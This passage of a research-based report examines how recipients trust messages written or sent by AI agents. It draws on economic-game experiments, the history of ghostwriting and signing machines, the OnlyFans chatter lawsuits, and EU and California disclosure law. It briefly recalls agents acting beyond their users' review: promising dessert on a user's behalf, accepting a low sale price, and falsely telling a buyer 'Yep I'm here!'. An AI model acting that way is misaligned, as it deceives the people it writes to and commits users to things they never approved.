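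Martin is responsible for his rule even if he hasn't read Helen's request and has never heard of her father. He could also read it tomorrow and leave the refusal in place. If he hasn't read it, she should tell him, but if he has, telling him again will look like pestering. Ruth could ask Owen whether he had seen her text, but "Did you actually read this?" is an awkward thing to ask a boss, and many employees would rather give up the day off. The agent should therefore state in its reply whether he has read her message, without waiting for her to ask, and tell her how to reach him before Friday.

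Martin could also let the agent approve any request that fits the rule and send him the rest. Helen would wait longer for a refusal, and he would have to read a few more messages a month. But he would know why she had asked before he refused, and if she held the refusal against him, it would at least be his own decision.

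## Trust measured with money

Most of the evidence that using AI makes people less trusted comes from rating scales. Participants risked nothing by answering harshly or saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Ratings can also differ from behavior. Helen could give Martin a low score for sincerity in a staff survey and still rely on him to approve her expenses. Trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability, which a questionnaire doesn't require. Economists therefore often give people real money and watch whether they hand it over.

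Ratings and behavior can differ in either direction. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) notes that people may say they distrust AI and still rely on its output. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, but did not punish them more.

### Ten dollars and a stranger

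To measure trust with money, researchers usually use the *trust game*, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Suppose Ruth gets ten dollars and an anonymous partner online gets nothing. She can send him any part of it, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends six dollars, he receives 18 and can return any amount. She ends up with 13 dollars and he has nine if he returns nine, but she has only four and he has 18 if he returns nothing.

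The amount Ruth sends measures her trust, and the share her partner returns measures his trustworthiness. If she sends *s* dollars and he returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, she ends up with 10 − *s* + 3*rs*, so she gains only if he returns more than a third. A purely selfish partner would return nothing, and if Ruth expected that, she would send nothing. In practice, players routinely send money and return some of it, especially if they can communicate first.

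The amount Ruth sends may reflect generosity or enjoyment of a gamble as well as trust. The game also covers only a small part of what she relies on Owen for. Returning nine dollars shows that a partner will share money fairly, but not that he would think to ask about her mother.

### Help with the wording

*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies, with 1,637 participants in total, that added AI-assisted messages to the game. Before each round, some players could write to their partner to win the partner's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the partner learned about the assistant and whether the writer expected the partner to learn about it. Trust barely changed, even when the partner knew about the AI's help, and players with the assistant finished their messages sooner.

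The researchers describe this as more trust per minute of writing, but that ratio rose because writing got faster while trust stayed the same. More simply, the assistant saved time and did little or no harm. The researchers' conclusion seems to cover players' own ratings of their trust as well as the money, so the use of real money can't be the whole reason these results look so different from the large penalty that Zhu and Molnar found for Alex's chatbot email. Someone asking a stranger for money also isn't claiming to feel affection, so the stranger loses little if the sender spent less time on the message.

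Recipients who don't know about the AI may even send more money. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 802 people in the UK play four rounds of a trust game. In each round, the reader saw a paragraph of political opinion and decided how much of 20p to send to its author. The researchers tripled that amount, and the author could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56p more on average when AI had helped with the paragraph.

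The difference was only 0.58p for paragraphs where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across, and 2.49p where it had changed this a lot. Other readers had earlier rated the same kind of paragraphs, and writers seemed clearer, better informed and more educated when they had AI help. People seem to have taken the polished style as a sign of honesty, though it was no evidence that the writer would share 20p.

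Writers approved the AI's paragraphs, but often with little review. They could edit the text until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and warning another group about the effects of AI help didn't make that group edit more. The extra trust, like the benefit of cheerful suggested replies, should carry over to messages nobody reviewed, as long as recipients don't know about the agent.

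### Promises picked from a list

An earlier experiment is more informative about why trust might stay the same overall. In July 2023, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues had 1,082 people play a version of the game in which a player can hide a betrayal (*Trust in times of AI*, 2023). If the first player doesn't trust the second, both get £1.25. If she does, he chooses whether to roll a die. If he doesn't roll, he gets £3.50 and she gets nothing. If he rolls, he gets £2.50, and she has a five in six chance of getting £3 and otherwise gets nothing. When she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he rolled.

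Some pairs couldn't communicate, and in others the second player could write a message. In a third set, the second player could write a message or pick one of five promises that ChatGPT had written, and both players knew this. The last column of the table shows the average value of trusting for the first player, which is £2.50 multiplied by the share of second players who rolled. Refusing to trust was always worth £1.25.

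| What the second player could send | First players who trusted | Second players who rolled | Average value of trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 46% | £1.14 |
| A message of his own | 56% | 66% | £1.66 |
| His own message or a ChatGPT promise | 51% | 76% | £1.89 |

The difference in trust between the two groups with messages could easily be due to chance, which agrees with the larger and apparently later pair of studies. But 82% of second players promised to roll when they could get a promise from ChatGPT with one click, compared with 56% of those who had to write their own message. First players trusted 57% of partners who promised when ChatGPT was available and 62% when it wasn't. Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that second players made more promises but first players believed them less. The evidence that first players believed them less is weak, because a five-point gap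 between groups of roughly 150 and 100 promises may also be due to chance.

First players were too cautious when ChatGPT was available. Trusting earned £1.89 on average, yet almost half took the certain £1.25. They were especially wary of partners who sent no message. Only 9 of 32 trusted a silent partner, though about two thirds of the silent partners rolled. Presumably, a promise had become so easy to send that not sending one looked deliberate.

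Second players kept 78% of the promises they had picked from ChatGPT's list, almost exactly the share they kept when everyone had to write their own, so picking a promise seems to commit people about as firmly as writing one. The researchers had instead expected untrustworthy people to leave their promises to ChatGPT and trustworthy people to write their own.

The second players picked their replies, so they had all read what they were promising. This matters more for whether they kept their promises than for the first player's trust. People keep promises because they want to honor their word or would feel guilty about disappointing someone, and both motives require them to know that they made a promise. Owen, for example, couldn't feel bound to bring a dessert that his agent had offered while he was asleep.

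### When ChatGPT makes the choice

In the games with messages, AI helped write the messages, but a person still decided what happened to the money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let ChatGPT make the decision in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. When ChatGPT decided for a player, that player still received the winnings, so anyone who treated the AI badly took money from a person.

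The participants played five two-player games. In the trust game, the first player can send 2 of her 5 units of money to the second player, and the researchers triple the amount sent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best, but only if the other player cooperates too. In the coordination game, players earn a reward if they name the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

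In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over a player's decision. In others, players chose whether to delegate, either openly or without the partner finding out. Where AI use was open, partners made one decision in case they faced a person and another in case they faced ChatGPT.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
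| Returned to a partner who had sent money, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Players treated ChatGPT worse in every game, though the differences were moderate. Some of their caution was mistaken, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, and a player who cooperated with it would have earned 8 units instead of 5. But in the trust game it often returned little, so hesitating to send it money was sensible.

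Players' generosity did not clearly differ between cases where their partner had chosen to delegate the decision to ChatGPT and cases where chance had assigned it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people mainly resent a partner for saving effort. In half the groups, players could personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, but this didn't help. Even then, participants doubted that ChatGPT represented the other person adequately. An agent that has read years of someone's mail might represent that person better, but the partner would have to believe that it did.

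When delegation was hidden, the penalty disappeared. Players knew their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, and they generally expected others to delegate, but they behaved as though they faced a person. Partners in these groups delegated 41% of their decisions, compared with 38% when delegation was open. Sending money was 12 percentage points less common when players knew they faced ChatGPT, so if they had allowed for the 41% chance of facing it, the share who sent money should have fallen by about five points. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, by contrast, the mere possibility of AI lowered opinions slightly.

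Hiding an agent from other people can make it look more successful than it would be if they knew about it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment that concealed AI help from the other players. Games with AI delegates produced the largest joint gains, but the researchers warn that these gains might vanish if people knew about the AI and became defensive.

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players who delegated to ChatGPT didn't approve its choices, so the experiment is closer to the case of an agent sending unreviewed messages than studies of AI-assisted writing are. However, the players didn't exchange messages, and the version of ChatGPT was from January 2023. Raters usually couldn't tell its decisions from human ones until they also read its written reasons, which were too technical. Current agents write far more naturally, so the wording would probably be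 less help to recipients trying to recognize an AI's message today.

### An AI label on a human player

ChatGPT's actual behavior may have influenced what people expected of it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided that problem by having people make every decision. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two members could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labeled as human or AI, but didn't know their own label.

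In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than players with the human label. The gap began with the first offers. Players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Less than a third of the earnings gap came from AI-labeled players being left out of deals, and the rest came from smaller shares in the deals they were part of. The gap remained even when all three players had agreed.

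Telling some groups that the AI acted on behalf of a human hardly narrowed the gap, which was 14.8p per round, compared with 16.0p when the AI was said to act for itself. The researchers couldn't quite rule out a modest effect of the description, however. A user's agent could be included in most deals and still earn less, and the user might never notice, much as people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market hardly noticed their disadvantage.

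### What people think an agent should offer

People may treat a delegate worse because they hold it to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, tested this in two experiments with 2,658 participants. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, on a scale converted to run from −1 to 1. They earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report what people generally think rather than just their own opinion.

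In the first experiment, someone divided £10 with a stranger who had no say. Half the British participants judged splits chosen by a person, and half judged splits chosen by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but the group judging the model rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate than the other group did. They rated even the equal split about 0.2 points lower, although the stranger would receive £5 whoever decided.

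The second experiment asked Americans how acceptable it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it just as acceptable for a model to reject an offer for its user as for the user to do so. They found it no more acceptable to reject a stingy offer from a model than from a person, but more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being unfair to the person it acts for. If so, a buyer who gets an unusually good price from somebody's agent, such as the low price Muse accepted for Robb's keyboard, may feel less entitled to it than if the seller had agreed in person.

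These experiments paid people for judging norms correctly, but nobody in them gave up money to enforce a norm. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would. Participants first counted emojis in five pictures and earned a £1 bonus if every answer was right. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer. Then 491 other people each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of people who had got everything right. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p, and they gained nothing by it.

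They destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five pictures, which cost them about 7p on average. The share rose steadily with the number of pictures. But they also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had never had access to the model, so a dislike of AI use explains only the remaining 26 points or so. (The game offered them little to do except destroy money or leave it alone.)

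Honesty about AI use had mixed results. People who reported using the model for everything lost 32% of their bonus, slightly less than the 36% lost when the researchers' records showed the same thing. People who said they hadn't used it at all lost 11.5%, compared with 9.7% when the records confirmed it. The second gap is small but statistically clear, and suggests that some people suspected a lie. However, everyone in the self-reporting group had to make a statement, while most people who write their own messages say nothing about AI use.

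The punishment experiment is weak evidence about messages. Participants earned money for a tedious emoji task, so those who pressed a button earned the same amount for much less work. A recipient who thinks a friend's message was too easy to write may feel something similar, but the friend wasn't paid to write it.

### Why the results disagree

The clearest explanation is that AI had different roles. In the trust games with AI-assisted messages, the partner had to predict what a person would do with the money, and the quality of the writing gave little reason to change that prediction. When ChatGPT made the decision, or seemed to, the partner had to predict what software would do.

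When a user doesn't review a message, the agent may have chosen only the wording or made the decision too. If Owen decides to accept Ruth's invitation and tells his agent to let her know, the agent only writes the message, and the small effects in the message studies may be a fair guide. If the agent also decides whether he should come, as it did under his standing rule, the results for delegated choices are more relevant. Muse's exchange with the keyboard buyer mostly involved delegated choices. Users who want to limit the damage to trust therefore have more reason to worry about what an agent decides than about how much it writes, at least in practical matters.

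Side-by-side comparison probably makes the penalties larger. Dvorak's participants decided what to do about a person and about ChatGPT together, and the people who destroyed bonuses considered 13 cases with different amounts of AI use. Someone who reads a single email has no human alternative to compare it with. But people also make comparisons outside experiments. A buyer who messages five sellers, one of whom replies through an agent, is in a similar position to the players in mixed bargaining groups.

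Most of the games were also single encounters between strangers, whereas friends can learn from experience whether to trust what an agent says. In an experiment on choosing partners, Jiang (2025) reports that disclosing which players were bots made people less likely to choose them at first, but the bots gradually overtook human players as people learned how each kind behaved. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that a single exchange of messages before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation with a chatbot from 49% to 84%. With communication, people cooperated with the chatbot as much as with a human. Neither experiment involved an agent that spoke for somebody else.

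However, the gap that Godazgar and colleagues found showed no clear sign of closing over ten rounds, even though the players labeled AI were people and had plenty of chances to show that they were human. Repeated play may correct a mistaken fear that an agent will cheat, but it gives people no reason to stop exploiting one. The other players may have learned that they could offer an "AI" less and still get a deal.

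Differences in stakes can't explain why the studies disagree, because players risked only pennies or a few pounds in almost all of them, whether or not the study found a penalty for AI. These low stakes do limit how far the results apply to larger decisions. People who would send 10p to someone who wrote a nice paragraph might read the same paragraph much more carefully if the writer wanted to rent their flat.

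Nobody seems to have tested a promise that the sender never read. The game that Bogliacino and colleagues used could test this if an agent sent the promise and the second player didn't see it. First players would see the same words as before, so perhaps 57% to 62% of those who received a promise would trust their partner. Second players wouldn't know that they had promised anything, so only 46% might roll, the same share as when nobody could communicate. Trusting would then earn first players £1.14 on average, 11p less than refusing. Those who believed the promise would lose money, although no person had set out to deceive them.

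## Ghostwriters and signing machines before AI

People were sending words they hadn't written, and sometimes hadn't seen, long before AI agents existed. Politicians have speechwriters, executives have ghostwriters, and some officials use machines that copy their signatures. Audiences have tolerated some of these practices for generations and reacted angrily to others.

### Speeches by someone else

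Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address, and the White House first hired someone mainly to write speeches in the 1920s. In 1961 the communication scholar Ernest Bormann called ghostwriting "unethical and deceitful" (cited in Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024, *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*). Audiences judge a speaker's character and ability partly by the speech, so a speaker who uses another person's words may get credit for qualities he doesn't have.

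In 1992, Matthew Seeger listed three assumptions behind executives' use of speechwriters: executives are too busy to write, a speechwriter is a specialist much like an accountant, and the audience somehow knows that the speaker had help. Being busy explains why someone wants help but doesn't excuse misleading anybody. The comparison with an accountant is weak because listeners judge an executive's character by a speech but not by the accounts. The case for using speechwriters therefore depends mostly on whether the audience knows about them.

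Audiences know in general that politicians have speechwriters, and they seem content with this as long as nobody reminds them during the speech. Jerry Tarver, another scholar of the subject, pointed out that most speeches would suffer badly if they ended with thanks to the speechwriter. Zhu and Molnar found something similar with AI. The general possibility of its use did far less harm than knowing that it had written a particular email.

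Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed 20 speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments. Most rejected Bormann's view, and one who wrote for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". Speechwriters have an interest in rejecting that view, so the practices they did object to are more informative. Some saw an ethical problem when the writer and the speaker hadn't worked together enough, or when lobbyists had supplied the speech. A speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister described "hours and hours of dialogue" about what the prime minister wanted to say. Another, who worked for the head of Cambridge University, thought nobody should deliver a speech they don't entirely endorse.

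Speeches also have a safeguard that messages lack, because the speaker has to say the words aloud. Even a politician who hasn't read his speech beforehand learns what he has promised as he delivers it. In Goffman's terms, he has given up being the author, but he is still the animator and, unless he objects, the principal. Owen was not even the animator when his agent wrote to Ruth overnight.

### From blog posts to replies

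Ghostwriting became more controversial when executives started blogs, where readers could answer them. *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) reports a survey in which 291 American public relations practitioners judged several kinds of ghostwriting done without the reader's knowledge. Three of the questions differed only in the kind of text, and in each the executive supplied the ideas and approved the text.

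| What the ghostwriter writes | Practitioners who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Posts on the executive's blog | 71.1% |
| Replies to readers' comments there | 56.3% |
| Comments on other people's blogs | 42.6% |

The executive read and approved everything in all three cases, so a lack of review can't explain the drop. The most likely reason is that a reply belongs to a conversation with a particular person, who expects the executive to be taking part. Most of what a personal agent writes to other people also belongs to conversations like this.

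The practitioners didn't always meet their own conditions. Of the 65 whose organizations had ghostwritten executive blogs, 85% said the executive always approved the content, but only 28% said the ideas always came from the executive. The sample is small, and only 8.1% of those invited completed the survey. Still, it may be easier to endorse a rule that the named author must contribute something than to follow it.

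Readers were less comfortable with ghostwriting. In *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, Gallicano, Cho and Bivins surveyed 1,518 people who read blogs by companies, politicians or nonprofit organizations. Most readers of corporate and political blogs expected a professional to draft the posts from the named author's ideas, so the researchers concluded that ghostwriting didn't generally deceive them. Too few readers of nonprofit blogs expected this, so the researchers considered ghostwriting unethical on those blogs. But enough readers of corporate and political blogs objected to ghostwriting that the researchers don't recommend it as a way to build relationships, even where most readers expect it.

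Some executives made a similar distinction. Michael Hyatt, then head of the publisher Thomas Nelson, accepted ghostwriters for books and the occasional article but not for blogs, especially not for Twitter. "If you try, you will be found out," he warned in Pro Rhetoric's *CEO says you can hire a ghost to write your book*.

### Rumsfeld's signature

In December 2004 the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported that the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had used a machine to sign condolence letters to the families of soldiers killed in Iraq. A retired colonel, David Hackworth, had exposed the practice, according to The Independent's *Donald Rumsfeld and the myths of war*. Ivan Medina, a soldier who had served in Iraq, where his brother Irving died, called the practice "an insult" in a comment reprinted in NZ Herald's *Rumsfeld under fire for auto-signed sympathy letters*. Republican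 senator Chuck Hagel said that some personal attention was "the least that we could expect" and noted that President Bush signed such letters himself (Lawrence Journal-World, *Rumsfeld to sign condolence letters*).

In a statement quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Rumsfeld to Personally Sign Condolence Letters*, Rumsfeld said he had written and approved more than 1,000 condolence letters but hadn't signed each one because he wanted them to reach grieving families quickly. He promised to sign every letter in future.

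If his account is right, he had reviewed the text of the letters, and had done more for them than Owen does when he approves a draft, although it isn't clear whether he wrote each letter separately or approved a standard text. The machine saved him little work, since signing 1,000 letters by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken less than three hours spread over more than a year of war. That may have made using the machine worse, because the families could see how little effort he had avoided. Unlike a machine's copy, a handwritten signature also shows that the secretary had that soldier's name in front of him at least once.

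The affair also shows how hard it is to prove that a letter is personal. Ted Smith, whose son Eric was among the first 100 American soldiers to die in Iraq, believed that his letter from the president had been stamped because the signature was thick and green (Salon, 2004). A White House spokesman said that Bush signed all his condolence letters himself. If that was true, Bush got no credit from Smith for signing by hand.

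Not every military family cared. In HMM-364's *A Marine's Father Speaks*, the father wrote that a condolence letter from Defense Secretary Rumsfeld was "not even worth opening", because Rumsfeld didn't know his son. He thought families would much rather hear from the men who had served with their son. But his son was alive, and the members of Congress who criticized Rumsfeld were already attacking him over the war, so neither his view nor theirs is good evidence of what most bereaved families felt.

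### Paid to be someone else

Rumsfeld knew what his letters said, but on some dating and subscription sites, paid writers hold whole conversations as somebody else. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) and VICE World News had a 37-year-old man in London take a job as a "chat operator". His first task was to answer messages as Julie, a 26-year-old woman who didn't exist. The men who wrote to Julie could trust or blame only the company that had invented her.

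OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, is closer to a user with an AI agent, because the person named on the account is real. Subscribers pay for a creator's pictures and videos and for the chance to message her. Some creators hire agencies whose "chatters" answer messages for them. For *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, Peachey (2024) obtained a 77-page agency manual that told chatters to make a subscriber feel he could "trust you more than anyone else in the world".

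Two former subscribers in Illinois sued the parent companies of OnlyFans. One of them, J. Fry, had joined mainly to have friendly conversations with models and show them photographs of his cooking, according to Court Watch's *OnlyFans sued after two guys realized they might not actually be talking*. He grew suspicious when the messages contradicted each other. The men also realized that a creator with 700,000 fans couldn't be answering them all. They had no proof that the models weren't writing the messages themselves, but said they would have paid less or nothing had they known. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that they had to sue in England, as the site's terms required (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds*, 2025).

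A similar suit in California has got further, but the judge has dismissed most of its claims. According to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026), he permanently dismissed the subscribers' fraud and racketeering claims and most of their contract claims on May 19, 2026. He allowed a privacy claim alleging that the agencies let chatters see subscribers' names, private conversations and video requests. He also let the subscribers rewrite an unfair competition claim against the agencies and two contract claims against OnlyFans. He was ruling only on what the subscribers had alleged, so he didn't decide who had written to them.

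OnlyFans invited people to subscribe with the words "Direct message with this user", but 43(B)log's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, this promise wasn't part of the contract. OnlyFans had also disclosed the use of third parties, which counted against the fraud claim. A company can evidently disclose enough to defeat a fraud claim without changing what its customers expect. However, the judge held that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, didn't shield OnlyFans from claims about its own promises of authentic contact.

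Agencies have begun to replace the chatters with software. *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (Marshall, Szep and So) describes two products. FlirtFlow can write and send messages by itself. Botly puts a draft in the message box for a person to edit or send, and its founder argues that this gets around the site's ban on AI chatbots. That person is often a chatter, but the subscriber paid to talk to the creator. If she hasn't read the message, he gains nothing from the chatter's approval. Botly may therefore be less safe than the distinction between unreviewed messages and approved drafts implies.

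These chats are probably the closest older equivalent to unreviewed messages from an agent. But the chatters wanted the subscribers' money, a motive most agents' users don't have, and some of the anger is about that. Owen wasn't charging Ruth for his messages, though she would still be upset to learn that he hadn't written them.

### Exceptions to every rule

In most of the accepted practices, the audience expects help, the named person reads and adopts the words, and the message isn't meant as a personal act. None of these alone is a reliable test of whether a practice is accepted.

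People who expect a ghostwriter aren't fooled by one, but they can still mind, as readers of corporate and political blogs did. If agents become as familiar as speechwriters, Ruth may no longer feel deceived when Owen's agent writes to her, but she could still be hurt that he left the writing to the agent.

Rumsfeld's letters show that reading and approving the words isn't always enough. Approval keeps false statements and unwanted promises out of a message, but it doesn't prove that the sender cared. In other cases, an author can answer for words he hasn't examined, and readers who want only his official position may not mind. In a discussion on Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that the named author of a ghostwritten work has to take responsibility for it but generally has assistants to check it.

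The third condition has exceptions in both directions. Ronald Reagan's address after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 expressed grief, and many Americans admired it although Peggy Noonan had written it. He said the words himself and was speaking to the whole country, so listeners had no reason to wonder whether he had thought of them individually. A lawyer's blog is hardly personal, but the lawyer Mark Bennett objected strongly to ghostwritten ones. In ABA Journal's *Are Ghostwritten Legal Blogs Unethical?*, he compares the practice to marketing yourself with someone else's résumé. But when the journal polled its readers about ghostwritten legal documents, 60% of more than 800 responses called the practice ethical and 14% said it was like cheating.

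The difference seems to be what the reader uses the text to judge. Clients may choose a lawyer because his blog seems knowledgeable, but a court mostly needs a contract or a brief to be sound. Families looked for signs of the defense secretary's attention in his letter, and the signing machine replaced one of the few, his handwritten signature. A ghostwriter or an agent does the most damage when it supplies the quality that the recipient thinks she sees in the sender.

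An unreviewed message to a friend fails two of these three tests, because recipients don't yet expect such messages and the sender hasn't read it. If it is also meant to show affection, it fails all three.

### What a secretary would have done

People who let an agent answer their mail could fairly compare it to the secretaries executives have always had. A good secretary deals with many letters her employer never reads, and few of the people who get her replies feel cheated. But she brings several things to the job that an agent may not.

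Recipients usually know who she is. She may sign her own name "for" her employer, and people who write often will have spoken to her on the phone. The communications consultant Shel Holtz drafted a similar disclosure for executives' blogs, which Gallicano and her colleagues quote in both surveys. In it, the executive explains that he tells Mary Jones, who runs communications, what he thinks and she writes it up, but that he reads all the comments himself. Some business letters used to carry a blunter note, "dictated but not read". It wasn't flattering to recipients, but they could tell from it that the wording was not necessarily the sender's considered opinion.

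A secretary also notices when a letter isn't routine. If Helen's request for a day off had gone to Martin's secretary, she would probably have seen the word "hospital" and asked him about it, whatever his rule about two absences. An agent may understand the word just as well, but it will ask Martin only if its instructions and settings lead it to, and a user can get those wrong, as Matt Robb did when he accidentally switched off the question that mattered most to him.

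Secretaries also report back to their employers. One who had accepted Ruth's invitation for Owen would have told him on Saturday morning that he was expected for dinner, that he had promised dessert and that Ruth's mother was having a bad week. An agent could easily do the same. Owen still wouldn't have written the message, but he would have brought dessert and known to ask about Ruth's mother.

Human helpers don't always have this kind of judgment. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often had weak ties to the president and known too little about his policies to write about them accurately. A Canadian government speechwriter told her that the approval process often removes what makes a speech sound like the speaker. An agent with ten years of someone's email could well have more information about that person than a temporary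 secretary or a chatter on her first shift.

However, it can't take responsibility in the same way. A secretary who wrote "Yep I'm here!" to a buyer waiting outside an empty flat would have to explain herself to him and to her employer, and could lose her job. This gives her a reason to be careful and the people she writes to a reason to believe her.

The California suit against OnlyFans, which concerned messages that their named senders hadn't written, also showed how responsibility is shared when people delegate work. The subscribers' law firm, Hagens Berman, had an outside lawyer, Celeste Boyd, draft several briefs. She used ChatGPT and ran out of time to check the result. The firm didn't fully check her citations either, and it filed briefs containing errors and invented citations. In December 2025 the judge fined the firm $10,000 and Boyd $3,000, according to Technology & Marketing Law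 Blog's *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*.

The judge had two parties to fine because the firm had relied on a person, Boyd, who used ChatGPT. If the firm had used an agent instead of Boyd, the judge could have punished only the firm. Someone who replaces a secretary with an agent is in the same position, since he saves her salary but loses the only other person who could answer for the mistake. Muse apologized to the man who came for the keyboard, but it lost nothing by doing so, and Robb still had to make amends himself.

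## Rules on saying that an agent is speaking

A secretary who signs a letter "for" her employer shows the recipient who wrote it and who is responsible for it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required much the same disclosure from AI agents. US states require disclosure in far fewer situations, but almost all have long had laws covering deals that software makes without a person's review.

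### The EU's rule for companies that make agents

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*). The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, such as Meta for Muse. Owen has no duty under Article 50(1), and the Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

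The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law noted. The European Commission addressed agents in July 2026, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission wants agents to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Its examples of covered tasks include managing correspondence and negotiating. An AI label at the top of an agent's email is one acceptable form of disclosure. On this reading, the rule applies to an agent that writes from Owen's account, and his name on the message isn't enough disclosure.

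The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the lawyers Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout point out that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the Commission includes agents that are merely capable of it. A provider could challenge this broader reading, but a company that advertises its agent's ability to send email would struggle to argue that it never intended the agent to interact with people.

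The word "directly" puts the legal boundary close to the one between assisted and unreviewed messages. If AI helps Owen write and he sends the result himself, Ruth is interacting with him, and the rule doesn't apply. The Commission exempts AI text that people have "properly reviewed and sent", but having the chance to review it isn't enough. Duquin and Fernhout add that the person must actually assess the text, not just copy and paste it. So the reply that the agent sent while Owen slept needs a disclosure, and the draft he read probably doesn't. The drafts he approves without looking are harder to classify, because the provider sees the same tap whether or not he read them, though it could notice if he approved a 200-word letter in half a second.

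This boundary doesn't match what recipients mind most. A love letter that AI wrote and Owen carefully approved needs no label, while a text about a train time does if the agent sent it on its own. Article 50(1) is meant to show people whether they are dealing with a machine, not how much effort a friend has made.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It applies only if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would recognize that an agent is speaking, and the European Commission wants "almost no doubt left". The Commission accepts coding assistants for professional developers and characters in single-player video games as obvious cases, but it warns that knowing that agents exist doesn't mean people can recognize one. The agents in Anthropic's office market might have qualified, since every participant knew who was trading. It is far from obvious that an agent is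 speaking when a message comes from Owen's address in Owen's name.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The agent must also disclose what it is if somebody asks or seems likely to be confused. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a hidden watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". An agent with its own account could therefore introduce itself to Ruth once. But if Owen and the agent share an account, she can't tell from a single notice which of them is writing, and the Commission expects services that mix human and AI replies to identify the AI ones. A shared account is therefore worse for Owen, who could face the disclosure penalty again with each labeled message.

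The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment to the Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed some deadlines, but Article 50 still applied from August 2, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Within the article, it delayed only the requirement that providers put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that this delay doesn't cover systems that interact with people. The delay applied only to systems already on the market before August 2, and it ended on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

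Providers outside the EU have to comply if people use their system's output in the EU. But the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't by itself make the rules apply to a foreign company that hasn't offered its system there. If Owen lives in Boston and Ruth moves to Lisbon, it's unclear whether his agent's texts to her count as incidental use.

### California's bot law and its newer relatives

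California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but exempts anyone who clearly discloses the bot. The law would cover very few personal agents because it applies only when the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

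An agent that answers dinner invitations is outside the law because it is neither selling anything nor seeking votes. A marketplace agent is closer to being covered, but the law defines a "bot" as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity isn't a person's. If someone has used an account for years and lets an agent run it for a day, the account probably isn't a bot in this sense. He also may not intend to deceive anybody, especially if, like Matt Robb with his keyboard, he doesn't know what the agent is writing.

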